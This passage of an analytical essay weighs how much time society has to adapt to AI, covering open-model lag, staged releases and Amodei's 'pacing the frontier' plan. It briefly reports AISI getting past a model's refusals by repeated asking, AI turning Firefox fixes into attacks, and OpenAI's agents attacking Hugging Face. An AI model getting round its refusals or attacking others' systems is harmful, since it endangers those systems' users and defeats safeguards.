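Even an eight-month lag is short compared with any of the adjustments above. Toner's buffer can start before a capability first appears, though, if someone sees it coming. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems and open models trail the first capable model by six, the hospital will be ready in time only if it starts a year before any model has the capability. Forecasting therefore matters more than the lag. Trend lines give some warning of general progress, but AISI counts the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 among the largest it has seen. A hospital that began preparing that month would finish in October 2027, perhaps a year after open models caught up.

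Cost won't hold attackers back for long either. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far and occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round the refusals by asking a few more times.

The buffer is even shorter for some weaknesses. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users and see where the flaw is. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by shipping fixes sooner. That is a much smaller change than replacing a hospital's computers, and a software company can make it in weeks.

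Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the article also includes the objection that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. It adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models reportedly leaves out open models, the ones that end the buffer.

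Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. She also applies the idea only to misuse by people. It doesn't cover systems that act against their developers' wishes, because that danger begins with the first model, inside the company that built it.

### Learning from each release

Another way to help society keep up is to release AI in steps. Sam Altman defended this approach to Congress in May 2023, saying that people and institutions "need time to update and adjust". He argued that people who had used GPT-4 could discuss AI better than people who had only heard about it. Companies can also stage a single release by giving the model to a few users first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch how those users behave, and others can prepare, before everyone has access.

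Smaller steps between releases make the first failures more likely to be small. A court that has dealt with a few invented citations can write rules before it faces thousands. But each release also gives competitors something to copy, so it may shorten the time left to adjust even as people learn from it what is coming. If the weights are open, the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

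Stepwise release also relies on public models giving a fair picture of what exists. They now give a less accurate one, since Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only from models it uses internally. Elon Musk expects research to continue while companies withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a dangerous model gives defenders more time if someone tells them about it, but it doesn't address harm that starts inside the company, which a Lawfare article describes as potentially among the most serious future risks.

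GPT-5 showed another weakness of the method, which is that people may draw the wrong lesson from a release. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued in August 2025 that the disappointing launch had undone much of the good that earlier releases did, because politicians would hear that AI was reaching its limits and see less urgency in preparing for it. Its main example was David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who wrote after the launch that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

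### Does expecting slow progress use up the time?

Transformer worried that people who expect slow AI progress may put off preparing for it. Suppose a hospital group needs three years to prepare for AI agents and its managers believe they have six. They can wait three years to start without any apparent risk. If they do, and the agents arrive after four years, the group will have done only a third of the work. Had the managers expected the agents in three years, they would have finished with a year to spare. A forecast of slow progress can therefore leave people less prepared even if it is only moderately wrong.

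There is less evidence that disappointment with GPT-5 has actually slowed regulation. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, both after GPT-5's poor reception. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI because its standards were late. The strongest resistance to new rules has come from people who think AI matters enormously. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", a reason that would make no sense to someone who believed AI had stalled.

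Complacency probably matters more in places nobody reports on, such as a school board or a small firm deciding whether to spend money this year. Newport and Marcus did not recommend complacency, so anyone who accepted their forecast and relaxed was ignoring their advice.

Starting too early also has drawbacks. In March 2023, more than two years before GPT-5, an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru replied that the letter distracted from harm AI was already doing, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the pause would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. His argument applies to AI safety research,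 but a hospital that had improved its security in 2023 would have benefited whatever happened to AI.

### Attempts to buy time

In 2026, Amodei changed his mind and supported slowing AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He called his plan "pacing the frontier," which is also the name of an open letter the essay links to.

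The plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which may need exemptions from competition law. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Amodei wants to start without legislation because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing very quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

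Amodei wants more time mostly for work inside AI laboratories. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use it to improve companies' operations, align models with human intentions, study what happens inside them, and test them better. He also mentions public deliberation, but the plan contains nothing about retraining or schools. A year of slower progress would help with those too, but only if somebody used the time for them.

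The pauses so far have been short. OpenAI stopped part of its training for about two weeks in August 2026 before releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In late September, it announced a broader pause on training its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2.

Anthropic followed with a delay of its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation and described what the company had done voluntarily. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, an Argentine news report, says the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Lotz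 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but at 14 index points a year, six weeks amounts to only about a point and a half of AI progress for everyone else.

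Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new generation of models takes 90 days to build and all the progress comes from using the newest model. A 14-day wait would then stretch each generation to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%, and a 90-day wait would halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

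A slowdown by the leading companies doesn't automatically lengthen the adaptation buffer. If they stopped for four months and the developers of open models didn't, the open models would catch up and the buffer would shrink to almost nothing. Society would still gain if the pause delayed the next dangerous capability. The length of that delay would depend on whether open developers can advance without a leader to copy, which nobody has tested.

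Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the plan is far too modest. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing, which encourages its competitors to race too.

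Neither government whose agreement Lifland needs has shown much interest. Trump has refused, and Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei still thinks stopping altogether is infeasible and undesirable.

Politics in Washington may be changing. Lotz reports that the balance of power will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while others want it to override state laws. Such a dispute can easily last a year. If Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect around the start of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.
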